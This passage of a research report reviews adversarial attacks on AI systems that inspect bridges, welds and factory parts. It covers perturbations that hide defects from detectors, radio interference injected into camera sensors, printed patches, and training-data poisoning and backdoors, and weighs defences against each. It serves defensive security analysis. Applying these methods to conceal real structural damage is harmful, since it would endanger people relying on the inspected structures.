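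Software first converted the raw recordings into curves that show how strongly each floor responds at each frequency. A small neural network then sorted the curves into 17 states of the structure, nine undamaged and eight damaged. On 500 examples not used in training, the network identified the correct state 98.6% of the time, missed no damage and raised two false alarms.

Champneys and colleagues then trained a second network to alter the curves. They wanted a single transformation that would make the model misclassify every input. This is harder to find than a change tailored to one recording, but more dangerous because an attacker could apply it continuously to live data. They trained the network to make the model give the wrong answer while keeping the altered curve close to the original. With white-box access, the attack made the model classify every undamaged example as damaged and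 all but one of the damaged examples as undamaged.

Judged by eye, the altered curves looked convincing, especially those that raised false alarms, which were almost indistinguishable from the originals. The curves that hid damage differed noticeably in how much they fluctuated. The attack changed the processed curves, not the sensor signals, so a real attacker would have to alter the data between the processing software and the model, or find sensor signals that produce the same curves.

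A black-box version of the attack, without access to the model's gradients, did worse. Champneys and colleagues compressed each curve to ten numbers and used an evolutionary search to find a transformation of those numbers. It fooled the model in almost every case, but the altered curves looked more like the state the attacker was imitating than like the original, so an engineer who looked at them would probably not have been fooled. The team produced a few convincing curves by attacking one example at a time and selecting the best results. They argue that a real attacker could be equally selective unless the operator limits the number of queries.

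Champneys and colleagues list three ways an attacker might gain access. At the sensors, someone could install an impostor device, feed in false signals or eavesdrop. A break-in at the data store could expose the training data and the model. An insider, espionage or an academic publication could also reveal how the model works. Champneys and colleagues consider white-box attacks more realistic for structural monitoring, whereas the NIST taxonomy calls black-box attacks the most practical in general. The disagreement is partly about whether the attacker is an insider. Regulators also face a trade-off, because requiring suppliers to disclose their designs can help them reject poor systems but makes white-box attacks easier.

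### Baby soothers and shaver parts

STAR, a European research project, studied this question in factory inspection, using parts from Philips's Dutch plant and from Iber-Oleff, a Portuguese maker of car air vents. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's hardest test, on the upper part of a Philips baby soother, where a defect could harm a child.

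Before any attack, the models classified between 93% and 98% of the pictures correctly. Three of the four attacks, including FGSM and PGD, reduced accuracy to below 30%, worse than the about 50% expected from random guessing between "defective" and "sound". The fourth, NewtonFool, reduced it only to 84%. Accuracy counts missed defects and false alarms together, so these figures don't show how many defective soothers would have passed.

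The project then paired each attack with five defences. Three clean up the picture before the model receives it: one reduces the number of distinct colour values, one compresses the picture as a JPEG and one smooths it. Each restored accuracy to 98% against DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, but a fourth cleaning method failed even against DeepFool.

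The fifth defence, adversarial training, adds attacked examples to the training data. Rožanec and colleagues rank it best overall, but they also write that all the defences failed against FGSM and PGD. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the second covers only the four defences that clean the picture. It is safer to conclude that adversarial training did better than the alternatives, but that the test is weak evidence for relying on it.

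Another defense is to check images for signs of tampering before they reach the defect-detection model. In *Machine Beats Machine*, Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues (2022) tested this on 1,194 images of a decorative part of a Philips shaver, some of them attacked with PGD. A program compared each image with a plain white one and grouped the images by similarity. It separated attacked from untouched images with at most one mistake.

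But the attacked images looked visibly different, so the tampering was easy to find. Two other models, despite having labelled examples, could barely tell the attacked images from the unattacked ones. That is strange for a visible difference and a reason to treat the whole result with caution. Rožanec and colleagues leave open whether the method would detect a subtler attack.

### Cleaning the picture can remove the defect

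Later studies mostly use MVTec AD, a public benchmark of more than 5,000 photographs of fifteen kinds of object and surface, such as screws, pills and leather. Detectors learn only from defect-free examples and then pick out defective ones. Without an attacker, several detectors reach an AUROC above 99%, so the benchmark is close to solved.

Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, attacked five anomaly detectors using PGD with a perturbation budget of 2/255. Before the attack, the detectors' average AUROCs ranged from 85.4% to 99.2%. Under attack, three fell to zero and the highest was 2.3%.

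An AUROC of zero means that every attacked defective part scored lower than every attacked sound part. An inspection system could still catch some of those defects, because the test raises the scores of sound parts as well as lowering those of defective ones. Suppose a sound part scores 0.3, a defective one scores 0.9, and the attack can move either score by 0.4. Altering both pictures changes the scores to 0.7 and 0.5, which reverses the ranking. A contractor who only wants a bad weld passed would alter just the picture of the weld, giving scores of 0.3 and 0.5, which are still in the right order. The system would then miss the defect if its threshold were 0.6 but report it if the threshold were 0.4. The benchmark studies mainly report AUROC, which does not show whether a defect would be missed at a given threshold.

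One defence is to clean the image before inspecting it. A diffusion model can do this by adding random noise and then removing it, which also removes the attacker's pattern. This works well in ordinary image recognition, but a diffusion model trained on defect-free parts tends to erase the defect from the image too. Cao and colleagues tested six strengths of cleaning with CFA, their most accurate detector. Light cleaning left an AUROC of 93.2% on unattacked images but only 22.7% on attacked ones. The best AUROC on attacked images was 53.2%, barely better than guessing, and at that strength the AUROC on unattacked images dropped from 99.2% to 78.7%. At the heaviest setting, the AUROC on unattacked images was 63.0%.

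Cao and colleagues used this flaw to build a detector called AdvRAD. It has the diffusion model repair the picture, then measures how much the repair changed. The repair barely alters a sound part but removes the defect from a defective one, and that large difference reveals the defect even if an attacker has added a small pattern to the picture. On MVTec AD, AdvRAD had an AUROC of 93.9% on clean pictures and 81.1% on attacked ones.

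Some defences appear to work only because they disrupt the test attack, for instance with random steps that make the gradient unreliable. An attack adapted to the defence removes this advantage. Because AdvRAD adds random noise, Cao and colleagues also tested it against an attack that averages the gradient over many random draws. On VisA, another benchmark of industrial parts, the average score fell from 81.3% to 73.9%. The defence held on average but not for every object, with scores falling from 72.4% to 51.2% for cashews and from 63.3% to 46.2% for candles.

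They also offer a mathematical guarantee, which would hold against any attack and not just those that somebody has tried. The method, randomised smoothing, judges many noisy copies of a picture and relies on the majority. If a share p of the copies scores above the threshold, no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can reverse the verdict, where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, R is about 0.32. Here the size of a change means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and by this measure the guarantee is small. A change of 2/255 to every colour value in a 256 × 256 picture has a size of about 3.5. The largest size for which Cao and colleagues report certified results is 0.2, roughly a seventeenth of that, and even there the certified AUROC for bottles is 12.4% at best. For a metal grid it is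 98.2%.

### What adversarial training buys

Adversarial training has a simple principle. At each step of training, an attack looks for the change that does the most harm to the current model, and training then adjusts the model to do better on that changed example:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct answer and L for the error that training is meant to reduce. The inner maximum represents the attack, and the outer minimum represents the defence.

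Adversarial training is hard to apply to defect detection because most detectors train only on sound parts, so their training data contain no defects for the attack to hide. The model learns to resist false alarms but does not train on disguised defects. Two teams found this weakness. Cao and colleagues gave adversarial training to two detectors, which then averaged only 4.9% and 26.4% under attack on a third benchmark, BTAD. Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, retrained six well-known detectors with attacked examples and tested them on MVTec AD with the larger budget of 8/255. The best, GLASS, rose from 6.7% to 26.7% under attack, still far worse than guessing, while its clean AUROC fell from 99.9% to 84.2%. GLASS trains with artificial defects, so including some in the training data is not enough.

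Nafez and colleagues also train their own detector, PatchGuard, on artificial defects. Software finds the object in a photograph of a sound item and distorts a small rectangle of it. Because the exact location of the artificial defect is known, the model can be trained on attacked versions of the image. The model is a vision transformer, a network that divides the picture into patches and calculates how they relate to each other. Nafez and colleagues add a training term that makes each patch draw on many others instead of a few. They reason that an attacker then has to disturb more of the picture. Adding the term raised AUROC under attack from 60.7% to 71.1%.

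The effect of adversarial training is clearest when the same model is trained with and without it. With ordinary training, PatchGuard's AUROC on MVTec AD was 94.7% on clean images and 12.9% under attack. Adversarial training raised the AUROC under attack by 58 points, to 71.1%, but lowered the AUROC on clean images by nearly 7 points, to 88.1%.

PatchGuard's loss of clean performance is larger when it is compared with GLASS, the best undefended detector. Given a random pair of one defective and one sound part, with no attacker present, PatchGuard ranks the sound part as more likely to be defective about 12 times in 100, and GLASS does so about once in 1,000. This is more than the slight loss that Nafez and colleagues regard as an acceptable trade-off. A bridge owner would have more missed cracks or more false alarms every day, in exchange for protection against an attack that may never happen.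 By a rough calculation, PatchGuard would rank more pairs correctly overall than ordinary GLASS only if an attacker altered every picture in more than about 15% of inspection runs and left the other runs alone. A real attacker would concentrate on the defects that matter, so the true threshold could be much lower.

Nafez and colleagues trained PatchGuard against 10-step PGD, then tested it against 1,000-step PGD and five other attacks that they adapted to defect detection. The lowest result on MVTec AD was 69.2%, close to the 71.1% for PGD. PatchGuard has no random step that would make an attacker's gradients unreliable, so these are reasonably direct tests.

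PatchGuard's main tests don't show the worst case for a hidden defect. In a picture of a damaged part, the attack they use lowers the scores of the damaged patches but raises those of the sound patches around them. PatchGuard's score for the whole picture is the average of its five highest patch scores, so the raised patches can keep the picture above the threshold for reporting a defect. Someone who only wanted to hide the damage would leave the sound patches alone. Nafez and colleagues describe that version of the attack and state that PatchGuard withstands it, but they don't use it in their main tests. The capsule results also suggest that the tested attack is not the worst case. PatchGuard scored 71.8% on clean capsules and 79.6% on attacked ones, but a worst-case attack could never improve the detector's results, because an attacker can always choose to change nothing.

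### Defending a detector that learns from four photographs

Factories that change products often may have only a few examples of sound parts. Khan and Krawczyk studied this situation with DINOv2, a vision foundation model (a large network that has learned general visual features from a huge collection of images). Their detector stores the features of one to eight photographs of sound parts and compares each new picture with them, without retraining the large network. The figures come from the paper's 2026 revision.

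With four reference photographs, the undefended detector scored 97.5% on clean MVTec AD pictures and 25.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. Other detectors' scores fell further, but the smaller drop here probably reflects a weaker attack, since PGD had to go through the stand-in network.

The defence has two parts. The attacker's pattern is tuned to the fixed grid of patches into which DINOv2 cuts the picture, so the first part shifts the picture by a few pixels in several ways, scores each version and takes the median for each patch. The second is a small network trained to turn the features of disturbed pictures back into those of the clean originals. Together they raised the AUROC on attacked pictures to 76.2% and left it essentially unchanged on clean ones, at 97.7%. Clean AUROC fell more on the other benchmarks, but still only by about 2 points on VisA and 2 to 3 on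 MPDD, a set of metal parts.

Khan and Krawczyk then attacked the defence with full knowledge of it, including its random shifts. The score fell from 76.2% to 67.1% on MVTec AD, and from 59.4% to 55.4% on MPDD, which is not much better than guessing. On VisA the better-informed attack was slightly weaker, leaving a score of 62.5% against 61.8% under the plain attack. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the adapted attack was not the strongest possible. The results make it less likely that the defence merely confuses the gradient. Khan and Krawczyk conclude that they rule this out, but one imperfect attack cannot do so. Their attack also raises the scores of sound areas in a damaged picture, so, as with PatchGuard, it is unclear what the results mean for hidden defects.

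The number of reference photographs matters more for security than for ordinary accuracy. With the defence in place, going from one photograph to eight raised the score on clean images by less than 2 points, but raised the score on attacked images from 65.1% to 82.6%. The smallest version of DINOv2 resisted attacks best, and the two larger ones scored 6 to 8 points lower.

The table lists the MVTec AD results. Rows with different budgets are not directly comparable, because a budget of 8/255 allows four times as much change per pixel as 2/255, and the attacks also differ.

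| Detector | Defence | Budget | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA | None | 2/255 | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| CFA | Cleaning by a diffusion model (best setting under attack) | 2/255 | 78.7% | 53.2% |
| AdvRAD | Measures what the diffusion model repairs | 2/255 | 93.9% | 81.1% |
| GLASS | None | 8/255 | 99.9% | 6.7% |
| GLASS | Adversarial training | 8/255 | 84.2% | 26.7% |
| PatchGuard | None (ordinary training) | 8/255 | 94.7% | 12.9% |
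| PatchGuard | Adversarial training | 8/255 | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| DINOv2, four photographs | None | 8/255 | 97.5% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2, four photographs | Shifted views and feature repair | 8/255 | 97.7% | 76.2% (67.1% with the adapted attack) |

Khan and Krawczyk also ran PatchGuard, which scored 92.7% on clean images and 68.3% on attacked ones, so a second team has broadly confirmed its robustness. Their own defence did better than PatchGuard on MVTec AD, but under attack PatchGuard scored 14 points higher on VisA and 11 points higher on MPDD.

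### The average hides large differences between objects

The same defence can protect one kind of object and fail on another. The next table gives the AUROC on clean data and then under attack. AdvRAD was again tested with the smaller attack budget.

| Object | AdvRAD (2/255) | PatchGuard (8/255) | DINOv2 with defence (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leather | 100 / 97.8 | 91.0 / 80.2 | 100 / 99.9 |
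| Carpet | 73.8 / 70.5 | 83.9 / 43.2 | 100 / 98.5 |
| Toothbrush | 100 / 95.8 | 100 / 90.6 | 96.7 / 71.1 |
| Metal nut | 91.0 / 85.9 | 88.8 / 54.4 | 100 / 71.3 |
| Pill | 94.4 / 39.0 | 81.5 / 59.1 | 97.9 / 58.4 |
| Screw | 99.3 / 87.6 | 55.4 / 56.6 | 87.3 / 24.1 |

Every detector holds up well against attacks on leather images and poorly against attacks on pill images. For the other objects, results depend on the detector. The defended DINOv2 detector is almost perfect on attacked carpets, while PatchGuard ranks them worse than chance. On screws, PatchGuard is close to guessing even without an attack, so its stable score under attack is not evidence of robustness. The DINOv2 detector falls to 24.1% on attacked screws, even with its defence switched on.

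Results under attack also vary with the choice of reference photographs. For hazelnuts, the DINOv2 detector averaged 54.0% under attack over three random sets of four photographs, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points, compared with 0.3 on clean pictures. Two factories with the same software and equally good everyday results could therefore differ widely in how easily someone can fool their detectors, and normal operation would not reveal the difference.

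MVTec AD contains no rails, girders or pipe welds. Since robustness varies this much between a screw and a toothbrush, an average over fifteen such objects is very weak evidence of how robust a detector would be on weld G. To find out, the owner would have to attack the detector with pictures of the welds it inspects.

### Why not simply swap the picture?

The benchmark attacks assume an attacker who knows the model and can edit the digital file before the model receives it. That person could often replace the photograph of a cracked weld with one of a sound weld, much as the pipeline inspectors in New York allegedly did with X-ray films. A swap requires no mathematics and works on any model. It also deceives a human reviewer, who could still see the crack in a subtly altered photograph. Champneys and colleagues similarly concede that an attacker with total access to a system could trivially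 bypass its safeguards.

An attacker who alters pixels can evade checks for swapped pictures. The photograph still shows the right weld, with its own rust stains and its true place and time, so a search for duplicates finds nothing. If someone finds the crack later, it is plainly visible in the stored picture, so nobody has an obvious reason to suspect fraud. Tampered software could also alter thousands of pictures on their way to the model without needing a picture of a sound weld to replace each one.

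Subtle changes matter more to an attacker in photographs than in raw vibration signals. Most people can recognise a crack in a photograph, but as Champneys and colleagues point out, a person is unlikely to see damage in raw vibration signals, so a reviewer has little to check the model's verdict against. An attacker also has no need to be subtle if nobody looks at the data that the model clears. At a plant like Ringhals, where analysts came to rely on the model, a budget of 8/255 may understate the danger, because it limits the attacker to changes a person wouldn't notice, even though that person is no longer looking.

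The assumption that an attacker fully knows the model is becoming more realistic in one respect. Anyone can download DINOv2, so an attacker who knows that a detector uses it can get the largest part of that detector. The attacker would still need the reference photographs and the scoring rule. Khan and Krawczyk gave their attacker both, plus 50 more pictures of sound parts. An outsider could photograph the same product and build an approximate copy of the detector, but Khan and Krawczyk's results do not show how well an attack on the copy would work on the original.

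A contractor who can only upload pictures and read the findings is in a weaker position, because repeated attempts leave a trail. The evolutionary search at Los Alamos needed many attempts. It ran ten times, each with 100 rounds of 100 candidate transformations, for a total of about 100,000 candidates if each round tested them all. An inspection service that usually receives a few photographs of each weld would have good reason to question a contractor who sent a thousand.

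## Can the sensor be made to record something false?

Researchers have used radio interference to add false patterns to the images that cameras record. They have also put printed patterns in front of cameras to make models overlook real objects or report ones that are not there. These experiments used barcodes, faces, street scenes and household objects, so they do not show how well such an attack would hide a crack.

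An attacker who interferes with the sensor makes the camera itself produce a false picture, so they don't need access to any file. The software then stores, signs and archives the picture like any other. Because the drone's camera never takes a true photograph of weld G, there is no original to recover from its memory card, as there might be if somebody had altered the photograph on its way to the model.

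### How radio interference gets into a picture

Each pixel of an image sensor collects electric charge in proportion to the light that falls on it. The camera moves, amplifies and measures this charge. The wires and metal tracks along the way also act as weak antennas, so a radio signal can induce a voltage in them that adds to the signal from the light. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, express the recorded brightness Y as

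Y = α(C₁ + C₂)

where α is the amplification, C₁ the charge from light and C₂ the charge from the attacker. The sensor measures only the sum. If light contributes 40 units and interference 20, the pixel looks exactly like one that received 60 units of light. C₂ cannot be negative in this attack, so the attacker can brighten pixels but not darken them. Cracks usually look dark, so in principle this could wash one out.

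CCD sensors, an older type that some industrial inspection cameras still use, are especially exposed to interference. They send the charge from every pixel along a shared path to one measuring unit, and interference can enter at many points along that path. The CMOS sensors in phones and most other cameras measure the charge at each pixel instead.

Köhler and colleagues pointed a CCD camera at barcodes on a cardboard box. At suitable camera settings, software normally read the barcodes in more than 99% of frames. Under attack, the rate fell to 1% at the worst setting, although the interference was barely noticeable in the picture. Longer exposures weakened the effect. The same method did not work on two CMOS cameras, but the researchers left open whether other methods might.

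In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues attacked the signal between the sensor and the processor and produced controlled glitches in eight off-the-shelf camera systems. In *GhostShot*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) improved on earlier attacks on CCD cameras by inserting chosen pictures, including coloured ones, into the cameras' output in normal light. They confirmed the attack on 15 commercial models, and it caused computer vision software to report forest fires and cancer patterns that did not exist. An attacker who can insert a fire might also be able to insert a crack, but the paper's case studies did not include one.

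In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used electromagnetic interference to produce semi-transparent coloured bands across the pictures from a CMOS camera. They showed the camera 93 street scenes on a screen, with and without the interference, and ran six object detectors on the resulting pictures. In the table, recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, and precision is the share of its detections that were correct.

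| Detector | Recall, normal | Recall, attacked | Precision, normal | Precision, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 71.9% | 51.3% | 75.3% | 62.8% |
| YOLOv8 | 75.0% | 55.5% | 73.6% | 81.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 77.4% | 60.7% | 74.5% | 66.7% |
| YOLO11 | 70.9% | 55.0% | 78.4% | 67.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 74.2% | 73.5% | 50.1% | 49.2% |
| DETR | 74.5% | 70.2% | 30.7% | 28.4% |

The four YOLO detectors lost 16 to 21 points of recall, which in an inspection would mean more missed defects. Faster R-CNN lost less than one point. Its design may explain this, but Faster R-CNN and DETR also raised many more false alarms to begin with. If a detector reports objects on weak evidence, its confidence can fall further before it misses one, so part of the difference may come from the decision threshold.

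A person looking at these pictures would notice the coloured bands, but interference can be less obvious. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) used an unmodified phone camera and tested seven face-matching systems on pictures of 50 people, without using any knowledge of how the systems worked. The interference raised the rate at which systems failed to match two pictures of the same person to as much as 100%. Fitzsimmons and Czajka describe the resulting lines as subtle to human observers, though this seems to be their own judgement, not the result of a test with viewers.

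Most of these experiments were done at very short range. Köhler and colleagues tested nothing beyond half a metre because their shielded box was small. Stronger transmitters would reach further, and Ren and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could hide a device beside an unattended camera. This would probably be easier with a camera fixed above a conveyor belt than with a drone in flight.

### A check inside the sensor

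Many image sensors have a strip of pixels, shielded from light, that the camera uses to set its black level. Electromagnetic interference can still reach these pixels, and in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used them to detect attacks. In their measurements, the standard deviation of the black pixel values averaged 1.5 in normal pictures and 40.4 in attacked ones.

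On four CMOS sensors, the check separated attacked from normal pictures with an AUROC of 98.0% to 99.6%. When the threshold was set so that the rates of missed attacks and false alarms were equal, both were between 0.9% and 4.2%. The check needs no extra hardware and very little computing time.

The mathematical argument for it starts with one row of black pixels. If interference raises the row's value by δ, the row escapes detection with probability N(θ − δ), where θ is the threshold and N(x) is the chance that ordinary noise stays below x. An attack on r rows escapes with probability

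N(θ − δ)ʳ

if the noise in different rows is independent. An attack with a 90% chance of escaping in one row would have only about a 0.003% chance over 100 rows.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues extend this reasoning to video. At an error rate of 2.7% per frame, they calculate that the chance of an attack escaping detection for 30 frames in a row is about 10⁻⁴⁷. That figure is far too low because the frames are not independent, and a signal weak enough to escape detection in one frame will probably escape it in the next. An inspection record may also contain only one photograph of a weld. If ten of 10,000 photographs were attacked, the same error rate would produce about 280 alarms, only ten of them real. The check is therefore better suited to deciding which photographs to retake than to proving an attack.

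Most camera owners also cannot use the method yet, because few commercial sensors let users read the black pixels. The researchers imitated these pixels by covering part of each sensor. They report that a leading sensor manufacturer and a large vendor have confirmed that the method is feasible in products. They varied the attacks widely but had no way to search for the strongest one that would escape the check, and they did not test CCD sensors.

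### Printed patterns and altered surfaces

An attacker can also leave the camera alone and change what it sees. The usual method in research is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that disrupts a model's answer. The changes in the previous section had to be tiny but could affect every pixel. A patch can be as bright and strange as the attacker likes, but it covers only a small area and has to work after printing and from different viewpoints. Researchers therefore look for a pattern δ that will

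maximise the average, over pictures x and viewing conditions t, of L( A(δ, x, t), y )

where A places the patch in the picture at a given size, angle and brightness, and y and L are again the correct answer and the model's error. The viewing conditions are simulated, and a patch often does worse when the real conditions differ from the simulation.

In one set of tests, adversarial patches lost most of their effect when printed. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) found that printed patches in the scene lowered two object detectors' average confidence only from 0.96 to 0.88 and from 0.98 to 0.93, so the detectors still found the objects.

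Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, tested patches meant to fool an object detector on an indoor tabletop with a cup, a bottle, a tennis racket and other objects. A patch overlapping the bottle reduced the detector's confidence from 0.67 to zero, but when they turned the patch 60 degrees about one axis, confidence returned to about 0.6. Another patch, designed to suppress every detection in the picture, had to be close to its target to work and failed when the image was overexposed.

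Coloured light caused the largest difference between simulation and reality. With the patch in view, the detector's overall score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.14 under simulated coloured light and 0.40 under real coloured light. Schack and colleagues call this a discrepancy of about 64%.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) also found that a printed patch weakened with distance. The detector's average precision, another summary score, rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from zero to nine metres. Some defences that find and remove patches also worked on printed ones, but one of them mistook people for patches. A similar defence in an inspection system might mistake a defect for a patch and remove it.

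Other patches do work in the physical world. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), a detector failed to find volunteers who wore printed patches in real scenes. *APRICOT* (2019), an older collection of photographed patches, found weaker effects in the real world but also a correlation between digital and physical results, so an attacker can learn something useful from simulation. However, according to *The Outline of Deception* (2025), making a patch as effective as possible inevitably makes it conspicuous.

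### The factory test that was a street test

*Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems*, a trade article by Amos (2025), says that a system called MAGIC produces patches that fool detectors "in real factory scenes", and that environmental factors cut success rates by up to 64% in field tests. Neither claim matches the research. The 64% is evidently the tabletop discrepancy under coloured light, which is neither a success rate nor a field-test result.

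*MAGIC* (Xing, Chung and colleagues, 2024) used language models to design patches for driving scenes, not factory scenes, and to choose where to place them. The patches were meant to make a detector report a stop sign that was not there, the equivalent of a false alarm. With patches inserted digitally into six street photographs, the average success rate over three detectors was between 79% and 91%. In the first scene, raising the detectors' decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced the average success rate from 81% to 59%. The main paper describes physical tests of three printed patches, at a bus stop and on a road beside a college. All three fooled YOLOv10, the most resistant detector, but detection confidence was generally lower than in the digital tests.

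There appears to be no published test of a printed patch against a defect-detection model, and the street results could overstate or understate how well a patch would work in a factory. A factory camera has fixed lighting, distance and angle, which removes much of the variation that weakens patches outdoors. But a model trained only on sound parts flags anything unfamiliar, including a patch, so it would be easier to cause a false alarm in such a model than to hide a defect from it. Amos recommends that factories print known patterns and run them through their own lines.

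Someone who can stick a patch on weld G can also paint over the crack. Painting has the same advantages as swapping the photograph, and it looks like maintenance. Patches make more sense for an attacker who can reach the camera but not the part. In *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), a sticker on the lens made a classifier give the wrong answer the attacker had chosen 52% of the time on average.

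### Vibration, X-rays, lasers and ultrasound

Camera results do not carry over to other kinds of inspection, because each type of sensor works and fails differently. For vibration, the closest evidence concerns small motion sensors in phones, scooters and similar devices. These contain a tiny moving mass, and *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (2019) describes how sound at the mass's natural frequency makes the sensor report movement that did not happen. Whether a bridge's sensors respond the same way depends on their design.

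Champneys and colleagues showed on their test structure that models that interpret vibration are vulnerable to altered signals. *Human threats in AI-driven asset management systems*, a case study of a model that monitors a bridge through its response to traffic, presents methods for making healthy signals look damaged and vice versa. Making a working sensor record such signals is a separate problem. CEA-List's *SHM* (2026) reports an experimental backdoor attack on a structural monitoring system, but a backdoor also requires tampering with the model.

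Research on attacks against X-ray and laser sensors comes mostly from security screening and self-driving cars. The survey *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2023) lists research on physical objects made to cause errors in models that search X-ray images for prohibited items. Baggage scanners and weld radiography both measure how much radiation passes through a material, but the objects, images and models differ. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) found that radio interference can alter the output of the laser scanners on self-driving cars, even after strict testing for electromagnetic compatibility. Scanners that measure tunnels or bridges may be better or worse protected. None of these studies tested ultrasonic inspection, the method used at Ringhals, so they provide no estimate of its risk.

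### What each check would miss

Shielding reduces the interference that reaches a camera, but it cannot fully enclose the camera because light has to get in. Köhler and colleagues note that a fine metal mesh over the sensor degrades the picture, that shielding traps heat, and that a strong enough signal may still get through. According to Zhang, Yang and colleagues, cameras that meet the ordinary standards for electromagnetic compatibility remain vulnerable because those standards deal with accidental interference. Shielding also does not stop attacks that use patches or paint.

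A camera can also detect interference by taking an occasional frame with the shortest possible exposure, at moments an attacker cannot predict. Such a frame should be almost black, so any pattern in it probably came from interference. Köhler and colleagues proposed this test for CCD sensors. It uses up some frames and may fail in bright sunlight. Like the black-pixel check, it cannot detect a false scene such as a painted weld, because the sensor records light from that scene normally.

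A reference target in the camera's view, such as a card with known colours and fine lines, tests the whole path from the lens to the file. Coloured bands, a sticker on the lens or blurring would distort the image of the card as well as the weld. But the card can only reveal distortion in its own part of the image. Ren and colleagues describe inserting patterns while leaving the rest of the image unaffected, and a patch on the weld would not change how the card looks.

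Comparing sensors helps most when they measure different things. Two cameras record the same paint, while an ultrasonic probe may detect a crack underneath it. One radio signal can disturb several devices, so Amos's claim that fooling two or three data sources at once is exponentially harder than fooling one is true only if the attacker has to defeat each one separately. Köhler and colleagues therefore recommend a second camera with a different model of sensor, which is less likely to respond to the same signal, though they expect only a limited improvement. Sensor readings also differ at times when there is no attack, so the operator has to decide how large a difference justifies another inspection.

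Physical plausibility tests check whether a reading fits what the structure could have done. A crack that measured 12 millimetres last year should not measure 5 this year unless somebody has repaired it, and if one sensor on a bridge records violent shaking while its neighbours record none, that sensor is probably wrong. These tests miss false data that looks ordinary, such as last year's reading repeated or a change introduced slowly over many inspections. They do not help at a first inspection, when there is no history. They can also flag sudden real damage as implausible, so an operator should reinspect the structure after a strange reading and keep the original data.

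## Can tampered training data teach a model to miss defects?

An inspection can fail even when every sensor check passes, because someone may have tampered with the model's training data. The camera photographs the crack in weld G accurately, nobody alters the file, and the model still passes the weld. Researchers have built models that miss defects this way in laser welds and in a monitored metal plate. The attack's success depends mostly on how much of the training data the attacker controls. On a real structure, it also depends on how the attacker's signal interacts with the defect it is meant to hide.

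### Accident, sabotage and backdoor

Training looks for the model parameters θ that make the total error on the training examples as small as possible:

minimise over θ the sum of L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, and L is again the error. The formula treats every label as correct, so training fits false labels as readily as true ones.

Some false examples get in by accident, for instance when an inspector overlooks a crack or saves the photograph in the wrong folder. The effect is easy to follow in a detector that compares each patch p with a memory M of normal patches. If the memory also contains a set C of patches from cracked welds, the patch's score becomes

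min over m in M ∪ C of ‖f(p) − m‖

which can be lower than before but never higher. At an unchanged threshold, this kind of contamination adds missed defects but no false alarms, so nothing draws attention to it. Suppose someone files last year's photograph of weld G among the sound welds. The cracked patch used to be 0.66 from anything in the memory and is now perhaps 0.15 from its own earlier picture, so the weld passes. Weld H has a different-looking crack and still scores 0.88.

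A saboteur chooses the false examples to do as much harm as possible. If D is the honest data and P the attacker's additions, the attacker tries to

maximise over P the error, on later inspections, of the model trained on D ∪ P.

*Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026) compared false labels and altered images as ways to tamper with the training data of a model that inspects steel surfaces. False labels in less than 12% of the training data could make the model badly misjudge how large or critical a defect was. Altering the images had little effect, even when the researchers altered more than half of the examples in a class. This kind of sabotage makes the model worse on ordinary parts, so a test on correctly labelled parts will probably expose it.

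A backdoor is designed to survive that test. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write its training objective as two sums:

minimise over θ [ sum of L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) + sum of L(x′ⱼ, t; θ) ]

The first sum is ordinary training. In the second, each x′ⱼ is an example that contains the trigger, and t is the answer the attacker wants, such as "sound". Mixing these examples into the training data adds the second sum, so the attacker doesn't have to touch the training software. A large network can usually fit both sums, so the model does well on an acceptance test without the trigger.

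### When a cracked part counts as normal

Defective parts in the training data can make PatchCore, a widely used memory-based detector, much worse at detecting those same defects, while barely affecting how well it detects others. In *SoftPatch+*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) added pictures of defective parts to the defect-free training pictures in MVTec AD until they made up 10% of the total. When the test contained only other defects, PatchCore's AUROC was 98.4%, compared with 98.9% with clean training data. When the added defects also appeared in the test, slightly rotated or shifted, AUROC fell from 99.1% to 77.8%. For hazelnuts, the score was 40.6%, worse than guessing.

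Accidental mislabeling is usually closer to the milder case, because a random mislabeled defect seldom resembles the next defect. An attacker can cause the severe case deliberately because they know which defect has to pass. Bridge inspection can also produce it by accident, because inspectors photograph the same welds repeatedly. If someone files a picture of the crack in weld G as sound, the next picture of weld G will closely match it.

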